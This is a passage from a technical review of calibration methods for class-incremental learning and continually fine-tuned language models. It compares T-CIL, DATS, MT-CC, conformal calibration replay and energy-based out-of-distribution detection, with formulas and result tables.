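T-CIL, the method that Hwang and colleagues propose, needs no held-out images of old classes. It alters the exemplars until the network makes mistakes on them, and then fits the temperature on the altered copies. The alteration is an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the pixels that pushes the network towards a chosen wrong class $y'$:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(x, y')\bigr)$$

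Every number in the image moves up or down by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction makes the wrong class $y'$ more likely. The loss for $y'$ falls by roughly $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradients, so with 3,072 numbers, an average absolute gradient of 0.05 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it falls by about 1.5.

The difficulty is to choose $\varepsilon$. With unseen images of old classes, one could simply try several values. T-CIL has only unseen images of new classes, so it sets $\varepsilon$ on those and makes the same $\varepsilon$ produce more mistakes on old exemplars. The algorithm runs after each task, when the memory already contains exemplars of the new classes too:

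1. Find the target temperature, the one that fits the held-out images of the new task.
2. Compute the mean feature vector of each class from its exemplars.
3. Pick out the exemplars of the new classes.
4. Search for the $\varepsilon$ at which these new-class exemplars, after perturbation, give the target temperature. Each one moves towards the class whose mean is farthest from it in feature space.
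5. Perturb all the exemplars with this $\varepsilon$. New-class exemplars again move towards the farthest class, but old-class exemplars move towards the nearest wrong class.
6. Find the temperature that fits all the perturbed exemplars with their true labels, and use it for every prediction.

Step 4 is a binary search for $\varepsilon$, starting with the range from 0 to 1. Each round tries the midpoint. If the resulting temperature is below the target, the exemplars are still too easy, and the search continues in the upper half of the range. Otherwise it continues in the lower half. Ten halvings narrow the range to about 0.001. The search relies on a larger $\varepsilon$ producing more mistakes and therefore a higher temperature.

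In the running example, step 4 might push a stored image of a maple, a new class, towards bus. Maples and buses lie far apart in feature space, so the image usually keeps its label. Step 5 moves a stored image of an oak, an old class, towards its nearest neighbour, maple, and the same $\varepsilon$ is often enough to carry it across the boundary. The network is then wrong more often on old exemplars than on new ones, as it is on test images.

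However, the algorithm doesn't measure how often the network is wrong about unseen oaks. The share of old exemplars that cross a boundary depends on how the classes lie in feature space. Hwang and colleagues checked whether this share follows the real gap in accuracy between old and new classes. Between task 5 and task 10, the real gap grew from 38 to 60 points, while the gap in error rates on the perturbed exemplars grew from 17.8 to 43.7 points. They call the two increases proportional, but the gap on perturbed exemplars is less than half of the real one after task 5 and almost three quarters of it after task 10.

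### How well T-CIL works

The table gives the ECE without any correction, with the temperature from new-task images alone, and with T-CIL. Both datasets have ten tasks.

| Method | CIFAR-100, none | New-task | T-CIL | Tiny ImageNet, none | New-task | T-CIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER | 27.7 | 16.3 | 5.7 | 32.6 | 19.4 | 8.1 |
| EEIL | 22.0 | 13.3 | 10.3 | 29.7 | 13.2 | 15.6 |
| WA | 8.9 | 5.9 | 3.9 | 11.0 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
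| DER | 22.4 | 6.2 | 4.4 | 39.0 | 11.3 | 6.9 |

For ER on CIFAR-100, T-CIL removes about four fifths of the calibration error, and holding out images lowers accuracy only from 56.5% to 56.3%. A later rerun in *MT-CC* gave T-CIL an ECE of 6.0 points, so the result seems reliable.

DER improves just as much, from 22.4 to 4.4 points, but the new-task temperature accounts for most of the gain, reaching 6.2 without any perturbed exemplars. DER's overconfidence must therefore be fairly similar on old and new classes. This would make sense if much of it comes from logits that are too large everywhere, for example because the final phase refits the classifier on a small balanced set.

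T-CIL did less well on CIFAR-10, where the memory held only 200 exemplars. It reduced ER's ECE from 28.2 to 17.7 points and DER's from 21.8 to 12.7. When Hwang and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into twenty tasks instead of ten, T-CIL reduced ER's ECE from 29.0 to 7.1 points and DER's from 24.1 to 5.8. On CIFAR-100, ER with T-CIL and 500 exemplars was better calibrated than uncorrected ER with 2,000.

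The gain for ER depends on treating old and new exemplars differently. Hwang and colleagues replaced the direction rule with three simpler ones on CIFAR-100:

| Direction of the perturbation | ECE |
|---|---|
| Random wrong class for all exemplars | 15.1 |
| Nearest wrong class for all exemplars | 16.4 |
| Farthest class for all exemplars | 14.5 |
| Nearest for old, farthest for new (T-CIL) | 5.7 |

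Perturbing all exemplars with a single rule mostly reproduces the new-task temperature, which gives an ECE of 16.3. This is expected because the search makes the new exemplars give the target temperature, and if the old exemplars react similarly, the final fit will also be near the target.

T-CIL failed most clearly with WA on Tiny ImageNet, where it raised the ECE slightly, from 11.0 to 11.4 points, and with twenty tasks nearly doubled it, from 10.1 to 19.6. Hwang and colleagues suggest that WA's shrinking of the new-class logits conflicts with the direction rule. The rule assumes that new classes are much easier for the network than old ones, and WA narrows that difference. Shrinking the new-class logits also makes the network less confident on new images, so the target temperature may come out too low for the old ones. Using the new-task temperature alone also made WA worse, which supports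 this second explanation.

Besides WA, which the paper presents as the exception, T-CIL also did worse than the plain new-task temperature for EEIL on Tiny ImageNet (15.6 against 13.2 points), and it did no better for EEIL on CIFAR-10. PerturbTS, which fits the temperature on altered copies of the new task's held-out images, beat T-CIL on Tiny ImageNet with both EEIL (8.8) and WA (8.6). T-CIL is still the safer choice of the two, because PerturbTS raised DER's ECE to 52.2 points on CIFAR-100.

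Hwang and colleagues chose the number of held-out new images separately for each method and dataset, from 100 to 1,000, to get good calibration with little loss of accuracy. This may slightly overstate T-CIL's performance, but for ER on CIFAR-100 the ECE stayed between 5.3 and 6.9 points over that range. The search also takes time. Serra and Buettner timed the calibration steps for all ten CIFAR-100 tasks at 511 seconds for T-CIL and 24 seconds for Replayed Calibration.

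### Held-out examples for language models

Language models' estimates of their own reliability also get worse when developers fine-tune them on one task after another. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) studied this in *Continual Calibration* using a different measure of reliability, coverage. The model gives a set of possible answers instead of one answer with a confidence, and coverage is the share of questions for which the set contains the right answer. The usual target is 90%.

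Conformal prediction builds such sets. Each answer $y$ to a question $x$ gets a score, $s = -\log p(y \mid x)$, which is high when the model gives the answer a low probability. For $m$ held-out questions with known answers, the method computes the score of each right answer and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold $\hat q$ is the score in position $\lceil (m+1) \times 0.9 \rceil$, which is the 181st for 200 questions. The set for a new question contains every answer with a score of at most $\hat q$. If $\hat q$ is 1.9, for example, these are the answers with a probability of at least 15%, so a multiple-choice question with probabilities of 62%, 21%, 12% and 5% would get a set of two answers.

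The guarantee comes from a counting argument. Suppose the new question is exchangeable with the 200 held-out ones, meaning that all 201 are equally likely to have come in any order. The score of its right answer is then equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the ranking, so it is among the lowest 181 with probability at least 181/201, which is just over 90%. This holds however good or bad the model is, though a poor model produces larger sets. The argument fails if the threshold is set on questions the model has trained on, because training lowers the scores of their right answers and makes the threshold too strict. It also fails if the threshold was set before the latest fine-tuning, because the scores have changed since then.

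Shihab and colleagues fine-tuned five models from the Pythia, Llama-3 and Mistral families on eight sequences of tasks and kept using the old thresholds. On the seven sequences with a fixed list of possible answers, coverage fell by an average of 20.6 points and accuracy by 5.4. The most extreme case was an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, whose coverage dropped from 92% to 61% while its accuracy stayed within three points.

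Some of the striking examples are weaker than they look. When a Pythia model was trained on the sentiment of film reviews, its coverage on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 87% to 34%, while its accuracy changed by only two points. But MNLI has three possible answers and the model's accuracy started at 30%, so it was already doing no better than chance and its accuracy could not fall much further.

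Their remedy, calibration replay, stores 200 held-out examples per task and never trains on them. After every round of fine-tuning, it recomputes their scores with the current model and sets a new threshold for each task. The average loss of coverage fell from 20.6 to 1.5 points, and accuracy was unaffected. On a mixed sequence of legal, general-knowledge and news tasks, the large Llama-3 model lost the following amounts of coverage:

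| Threshold | Coverage lost (points) |
|---|---|
| Old thresholds, never updated | 33.1 |
| One threshold from the newest task only | 12.8 |
| Temperature scaling for each task | 11.4 |
| One threshold from all tasks' held-out examples | 5.6 |
| Calibration replay, one threshold per task | 1.8 |
| One threshold per task from 1,000 fresh examples | 1.1 |

As with image classifiers, data from the newest task alone corrects confidence poorly, and old examples that the model has not trained on work much better. Ordinary replay does not remove the need for these unseen examples. When the model trained on stored examples amounting to 5% of the old data, accuracy fell by only 1.7 points, but coverage still fell by 22.8 points.

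The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of held-out examples, so any particular set can miss the target. According to the paper's bound, coverage with 200 examples is within 9.6 points of 90% with 95% probability. The measured losses were much smaller, falling from 4.8 points with 50 examples to 0.6 with 1,000.

Calibration replay is harder to use in class-incremental learning because the learner must know which task a question belongs to to pick the right threshold. Without the task number, it can use only one threshold for all tasks. That threshold guarantees 90% coverage over the mixture of tasks, but coverage can be too high on one task and too low on another.

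The held-out examples also take up more memory than they seem to. Shihab and colleagues compare the 1,600 held-out examples for eight tasks with about 100,000 for ordinary replay of 1% of the training data. But their tasks had 10,000 training examples each, so 1% of the data for eight tasks is only 800 examples. For the ten CIFAR-100 tasks, 200 held-out images per task would fill the usual memory of 2,000 and leave no room for replay images.

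## Is one correction enough for both old and new classes?

T-CIL and Replayed Calibration use one temperature for all classes, although a network trained with replay is far more accurate on new classes than on old ones.

The network in the earlier example gives every prediction a margin of 4 and is right on 95% of new images and 60% of old ones. If 90% of the test images are old, a single temperature of 7.2 lowers its confidence to 63.5%, which equals its overall accuracy. The pooled ECE is then zero, but on new images the network has gone from 3 points overconfident to 31.5 points underconfident.

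Serra and Buettner fitted a separate temperature to each task's held-out images. They found that the best temperature fluctuated across the older tasks and fell for the most recent ones.

A shared temperature can improve average calibration but worsen it on the newest task. On CIFAR-100, Replayed Calibration and T-CIL cut the average per-task ECE from 35.6 to about 10 points, but raised ECE on the last task by 6.4 and 7.1 points. These increases varied a lot over three runs (standard deviations of 6.0 and 3.7), but both methods worsened calibration on the newest task on all five of the study's datasets.

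### DATS: a temperature that depends on distance

Serra and Buettner's own method, Distance-Aware Temperature Scaling (DATS), gives higher or lower temperatures to classes according to how far they lie from the current task. It works in four steps:

1. Compute a prototype for every class seen so far, using a calibration memory like that of Li and colleagues.
2. Measure each class's distance to the nearest class of the current task, $d(c) = \min_{c'}\,(1 - \cos(\mu_c, \mu_{c'}))$, and rescale the distances to run from 0 to 1. New classes get a distance of about 0.
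3. Fit a base temperature and a slope, $T = w\,d + T_{\text{base}}$, on the calibration memory. The fit minimises the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true labels.
4. At test time, match each test image to its nearest prototype. Keep the most common classes until they cover at least 60% of the images, average their distances, and use the resulting temperature for the whole test set.

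Suppose $T_{\text{base}}$ is 1.5, $w$ is 4, and the test set comes from an early task. The prototypes match 40% of its images to oak, 25% to bus and the rest to various other classes. Oak and bus together cover 65%, so DATS averages their distances. If these are 0.3 and 0.8, the average is 0.55 and the temperature is $1.5 + 4 \times 0.55 = 3.7$. A test set from the newest task would get a temperature of about 1.5.

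The table gives the average ECE over all tasks at the end of training and, in brackets, the change in ECE on the newest task compared with no correction:

| Dataset | No correction | Replayed Calibration | T-CIL | DATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 30.8 | 12.2 (+7.7) | 12.3 (+7.3) | 8.8 (−2.3) |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.6 | 10.0 (+6.4) | 9.6 (+7.1) | 7.6 (−1.3) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 38.1 | 14.5 (+7.2) | 10.5 (+16.8) | 11.8 (−2.7) |
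| Blood cells | 16.5 | 9.9 (+12.5) | 10.1 (+13.3) | 9.9 (+0.2) |
| Skin lesions | 16.5 | 14.3 (+14.8) | 13.1 (+9.6) | 12.5 (−1.9) |

On the two medical datasets, the average error hardly differs between methods, given the variation between runs. DATS does change how the error is distributed across classes, since it leaves the newest and rarest classes about as well calibrated as before.

T-CIL has the lower average on Tiny ImageNet because its temperature there is much higher. Judging by the table, it did better than DATS by about 4 points on each of the nine old tasks and worse by 19 on the newest. Which method is preferable depends on whether the newest classes matter more than any other tenth of the data.

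T-CIL's task is also harder because it uses no held-out images of old classes. On CIFAR-100, DATS did just as well with 2,000 held-out images (7.5 points) as with 4,000, but 2,000 is still the size of the usual replay memory.

### What happens when the test images are mixed

Serra and Buettner score each task's test set separately, so every group of images given to DATS comes from a single task. DATS therefore has much of the task information that is supposed to be unavailable in class-incremental learning. Serra and Buettner acknowledge that the method relies on the matched classes being a good proxy for the task, and that this proxy may be weaker when the data stream changes quickly.

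If one test set contained images from all 100 classes, the most common matches would be a mix of old and new classes, and DATS would use one temperature for everything, like other single-temperature methods. If a hospital tested one patient's photograph at a time, DATS would have to rely on a single nearest-prototype match, from a network that is right on 45% of images in the CIFAR-100 experiment.

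Their test of the 60% threshold shows how sensitive the method is to wrong matches. Raising the threshold to 80%, which lets in more classes that don't belong to the task, increased average ECE from 8.8 to 12.5 points on CIFAR-10 and from 7.6 to 8.7 on CIFAR-100. Lowering it to 40% reduced average ECE to 6.5 on CIFAR-100 and to 10.3 on Tiny ImageNet, level with T-CIL. A test on shuffled images from all tasks would be more informative than any of these.

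Distance is also an odd way to decide how much correction a class needs. Oak is among the old classes most likely to be harmed when maple is added, because the two look alike, yet its short distance to maple gives it a lower temperature than bus. This may matter little when DATS averages over several classes, but it would matter if DATS had to treat images one by one.

### MT-CC: two temperatures and a router

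Yun, Choi and Han choose a temperature for each image separately in *MT-CC* (October 2026). Their method, multi-group temperature scaling, keeps two temperatures and trains a very small network, the router, to decide which one an image gets. The router sees only quantities computed from the classifier's logits:

- the margin between the two highest logits, because overconfidence grows with the margin in class-incremental learning;
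- the total probability on old classes and the total on new classes;
- the full list of class probabilities.

The router is a single linear layer followed by a softmax over the two groups.

The calibration images are the altered exemplars that T-CIL produces. The researchers split them in half and use the first half to train the router and the temperatures together. A hard choice of group has no gradient, so during training each image gets a weighted mixture of both corrections:

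$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)} \log \sum_{m=1}^{2} g_m(x)\,\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z(x)}{T_m}\right)_y$$

Here $g_m(x)$ is the router's weight for group $m$. The method then assigns each image in the second half to its more probable group and refits each group's temperature in the ordinary way. Each new task starts from the previous task's router and temperatures.

This loss alone turned out to be a poor guide to calibration. When the researchers shifted the router's decisions and refitted the temperatures, some versions had a loss within 0.1% of the best but a test ECE more than 15% higher than that of the learned router. They therefore added a second term that compares accuracy with average confidence inside each group $G_m$:

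$$L_{\text{GDCA}} = \sum_{m} w_m\,\bigl|\text{Acc}(G_m) - \text{Conf}(G_m)\bigr|, \qquad w_m \propto \sqrt{|G_m|}$$

The term also keeps the router from sending nearly all images to one group. Without it, the smaller group held fewer than 20% of the test images in a fifth of cases, compared with 4.4% of cases with it. Removing the term raised ECE modestly, from 4.5 to 4.8 points on CIFAR-100 and from 10.2 to 11.8 on CIFAR-10.

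With plain replay, the ECE came out as follows. These are stage averages with all classes pooled, so they are not comparable with Serra and Buettner's figures:

| Dataset | Exemplars | No correction | T-CIL | MT-CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 200 | 28.5 | 15.3 | 10.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,000 | 27.6 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 2,000 | 45.7 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| ImageNet | 5,000 | 30.0 | 13.5 | 12.6 |
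| ImageNet | 10,000 | 22.5 | 7.7 | 7.3 |
| ImageNet | 20,000 | 16.4 | 10.6 | 8.4 |

MT-CC beat T-CIL in every row, by 0.5 to 5 points. On ImageNet, both methods did worse with 20,000 exemplars than with 10,000, although the uncorrected network was better calibrated with the larger memory. One possible reason is that a larger memory makes old classes easier while T-CIL's altered exemplars stay just as hard, so the temperature is too high.

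Most of the improvement over no correction comes from T-CIL's exemplars, and the second temperature adds a little. When both were fitted only to real images of the newest task, MT-CC had an ECE of 16.0 points on CIFAR-100 and an ordinary single temperature had 16.1. The paper attributes the gains to the multi-group design, but that comparison doesn't support this. MT-CC's lead over T-CIL also depended on the amount of calibration data. It was about 0.3 points with 500 to 1,500 samples, well within the variation between runs, and reached 1.5 points only with 2,000.

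The second temperature seems to address a problem specific to learning classes task by task. On a network trained on all 100 classes at once, the router sent every image to one group, and both methods had an ECE of 0.9. Using more than two groups did not help in the class-incremental case.

### Why the true tasks did not help more

The researchers also tested two corrections that used each image's true task, which a real learner would not know. One fitted a temperature for each task, and the other fitted one for all old tasks and one for the new task. Their ECEs on CIFAR-100 were 5.9 and 6.0 points, worse than MT-CC's 4.5 and hardly better than T-CIL's single temperature.

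It is surprising that the router beats true task labels if the problem is that tasks need different temperatures. One reason is that predictions within a task also differ, with high-margin predictions needing more correction than low-margin ones. Another may be that the per-task temperatures came from the same altered exemplars, as the set-up suggests, and so inherited any errors in how those exemplars represent each old task. Serra and Buettner fitted theirs to real held-out images, so the two results don't conflict. The comparison shows the router's advantage only with this calibration data, and a learner with real old images might benefit more from the labels.

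The average also makes every method here look better calibrated than it was after the tenth task, when ECE was 8.0 points for MT-CC and about 10.4 for both versions with true task labels.

MT-CC improved on T-CIL with all five other learning methods the researchers tried on CIFAR-100, and its ECE with DER was 4.1 points. But the second temperature barely helped BiC, whose ECE was 27.5 points with T-CIL and 26.7 with MT-CC. The researchers don't explain why. BiC already rescales the new-class logits, and Hwang and colleagues blamed a similar adjustment for T-CIL's poor results with WA, so the altered exemplars may misrepresent BiC's errors too.

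With a temperature fitted only to new images, DER's ECE was 17.7 points in these experiments and 6.2 in those of Hwang and colleagues. The lower figure suggested that DER is about equally overconfident on old and new classes, but the higher one suggests that it isn't. The two results probably differ because of the training settings.

### New images and new predictions

The two methods seem to give conflicting results for the newest classes. In Serra and Buettner's measurements, the newest tasks need the lowest temperatures. MT-CC puts most images of the newest classes in the group with the higher temperature, along with many images of old classes.

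Both can be right, because a network classifies an image from its features alone, with no information about which task it comes from. In the replay experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the network correctly classified 84% of the images from the newest classes, but it also labelled so many images from old classes as new that at most 30% of its new-class predictions were correct.

A confidence of about 84% is correct if only images of new classes arrive, but a prediction of "maple" should have much lower confidence if all classes arrive in equal numbers. A real maple and an oak that the network mistakes for one can produce nearly the same logits, so any correction based on logits has to treat them alike. Setting the right confidence for predictions of "maple" therefore leaves the network somewhat underconfident on real maples.

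The damage that T-CIL does to the newest task matters for the people whose images belong to those classes. In the hospital example, staff would review many correct diagnoses of a newly added lesion. But this damage does not show that the network's predictions of the newest classes are underconfident on a mixed stream. A method that restored high confidence to all of them could let many old lesions misdiagnosed as the new one pass without review.

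### Images of classes the network never learned

Temperature scaling assumes that every input belongs to a class the network has learned. Methods for detecting inputs that don't usually give each input a score and reject those on the wrong side of a threshold. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (2025) identifies overconfidence as the main obstacle, since trained networks often give high confidence to unrelated inputs.

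In *TOOD*, ElAraby, Nashed and Paull (2026) studied how this ability decays as tasks accumulate. They start from the energy score, $E(x) = \log\sum_c e^{z_c}$, which is high when at least one logit is high. They measure detection by the AUROC, the probability that a random image of a known class scores higher than a random unknown one, so guessing gives 50%. For iCaRL on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for the first task's images fell by 35 points over five tasks, although the network still classified those images accurately. The average energy of those images had dropped from about 18 to 6, while unknown images scored between 6 and 8.

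If all the logits drop by the same amount, accuracy and confidence don't change, but the energy score does. Rescaling every score in the same way would not improve the AUROC, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

ElAraby and colleagues instead compute a separate energy $E_t$ from the logits of each task's classes, shift it so that every task has the same average on stored images, and take the highest:

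$$S(x) = \max_t\,\bigl[E_t(x) + \mu_{\text{newest}} - \mu_t\bigr]$$

Suppose stored images have an average energy of 6 for task 1 and 18 for task 10. An oak from task 1 has energies of 6 for task 1 and 4 for task 10, while an unknown image has 3 and 8. Ordinary energy ranks the unknown image higher, at about 8 against 6. Adding 12 to the task 1 energies ranks the oak higher, at 18 against 15.

On CIFAR-10 this raised the AUROC from 61.2% to 69.3% for Dark Experience Replay and from 67.2% to 71.6% for BiC. WA gained almost nothing on CIFAR-10 and lost 0.2 points on CIFAR-100, presumably because it already keeps old and new logits at similar sizes. Simply using softmax confidence as the score gave Dark Experience Replay nearly the same AUROC on CIFAR-10 (69.0%), and it was better for iCaRL on CIFAR-100 (61.5% against 58.4%).

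Stored images may also be an unreliable reference if the network has memorised them. Their energy would then probably be higher than that of unseen images from the same task, making the shift for old tasks too small. The method also does not help detectors that measure distance in feature space. On CIFAR-10, the typical distance from an unknown image to the nearest known one fell by about 28% as new classes filled that space, and shifting scores could not restore it.

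### What an average ECE hides

Even when researchers compute ECE task by task, one poorly calibrated task out of ten can have little effect on the average. On Tiny ImageNet, T-CIL's extra 16.8 points of ECE on the newest task added only 1.7 to the average.

In language-model experiments by Shihab and colleagues, a Pythia model was trained on six language tasks in turn. Its coverage with the old thresholds then averaged 93%, above the 90% target, but was only 80% on judging whether sentences are grammatical. Coverage was 100% on two other tasks, where the prediction sets were probably too large to be much use. Changes in accuracy explained only 18% of the variation in how far coverage moved, so tracking accuracy would not have given a reliable warning.

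Anyone relying on such a network should ask for confidence minus accuracy on each task after the last stage of training. The sign matters because overconfidence lets mistakes pass without review, while underconfidence sends correct answers for needless review.

Results for the worst task should be reported separately, and Serra and Buettner propose using the largest change in ECE on any task after a correction. Both single-temperature methods made at least one task worse on every dataset, while DATS left its worst case roughly unchanged or slightly better. This measure detects harm but cannot show that a network is well calibrated, since it is exactly zero when no correction is applied. The first CIFAR-10 task in the *MT-CC* experiments ended 71 points overconfident, and a correction that removed 10 of those points would count as a success. The highest remaining ECE on any task should therefore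 be reported too.

Per-task ECE estimates are noisier than pooled ones. With 1,000 test images spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated network would still have an ECE of about 3 points by chance. A difference of one or two points between methods on a single task therefore means little without repeated runs, and the noise is even larger on rare medical classes.

Grouping results by true task is not enough either, because the user sees only the predicted class. The test should include a shuffled stream with old and new classes in the proportions expected in use, and report accuracy separately for confident predictions of old classes and of new ones. The hospital needs to know how many of the diagnoses above its review threshold are wrong, and whether most of the wrong ones name the lesion it added last.
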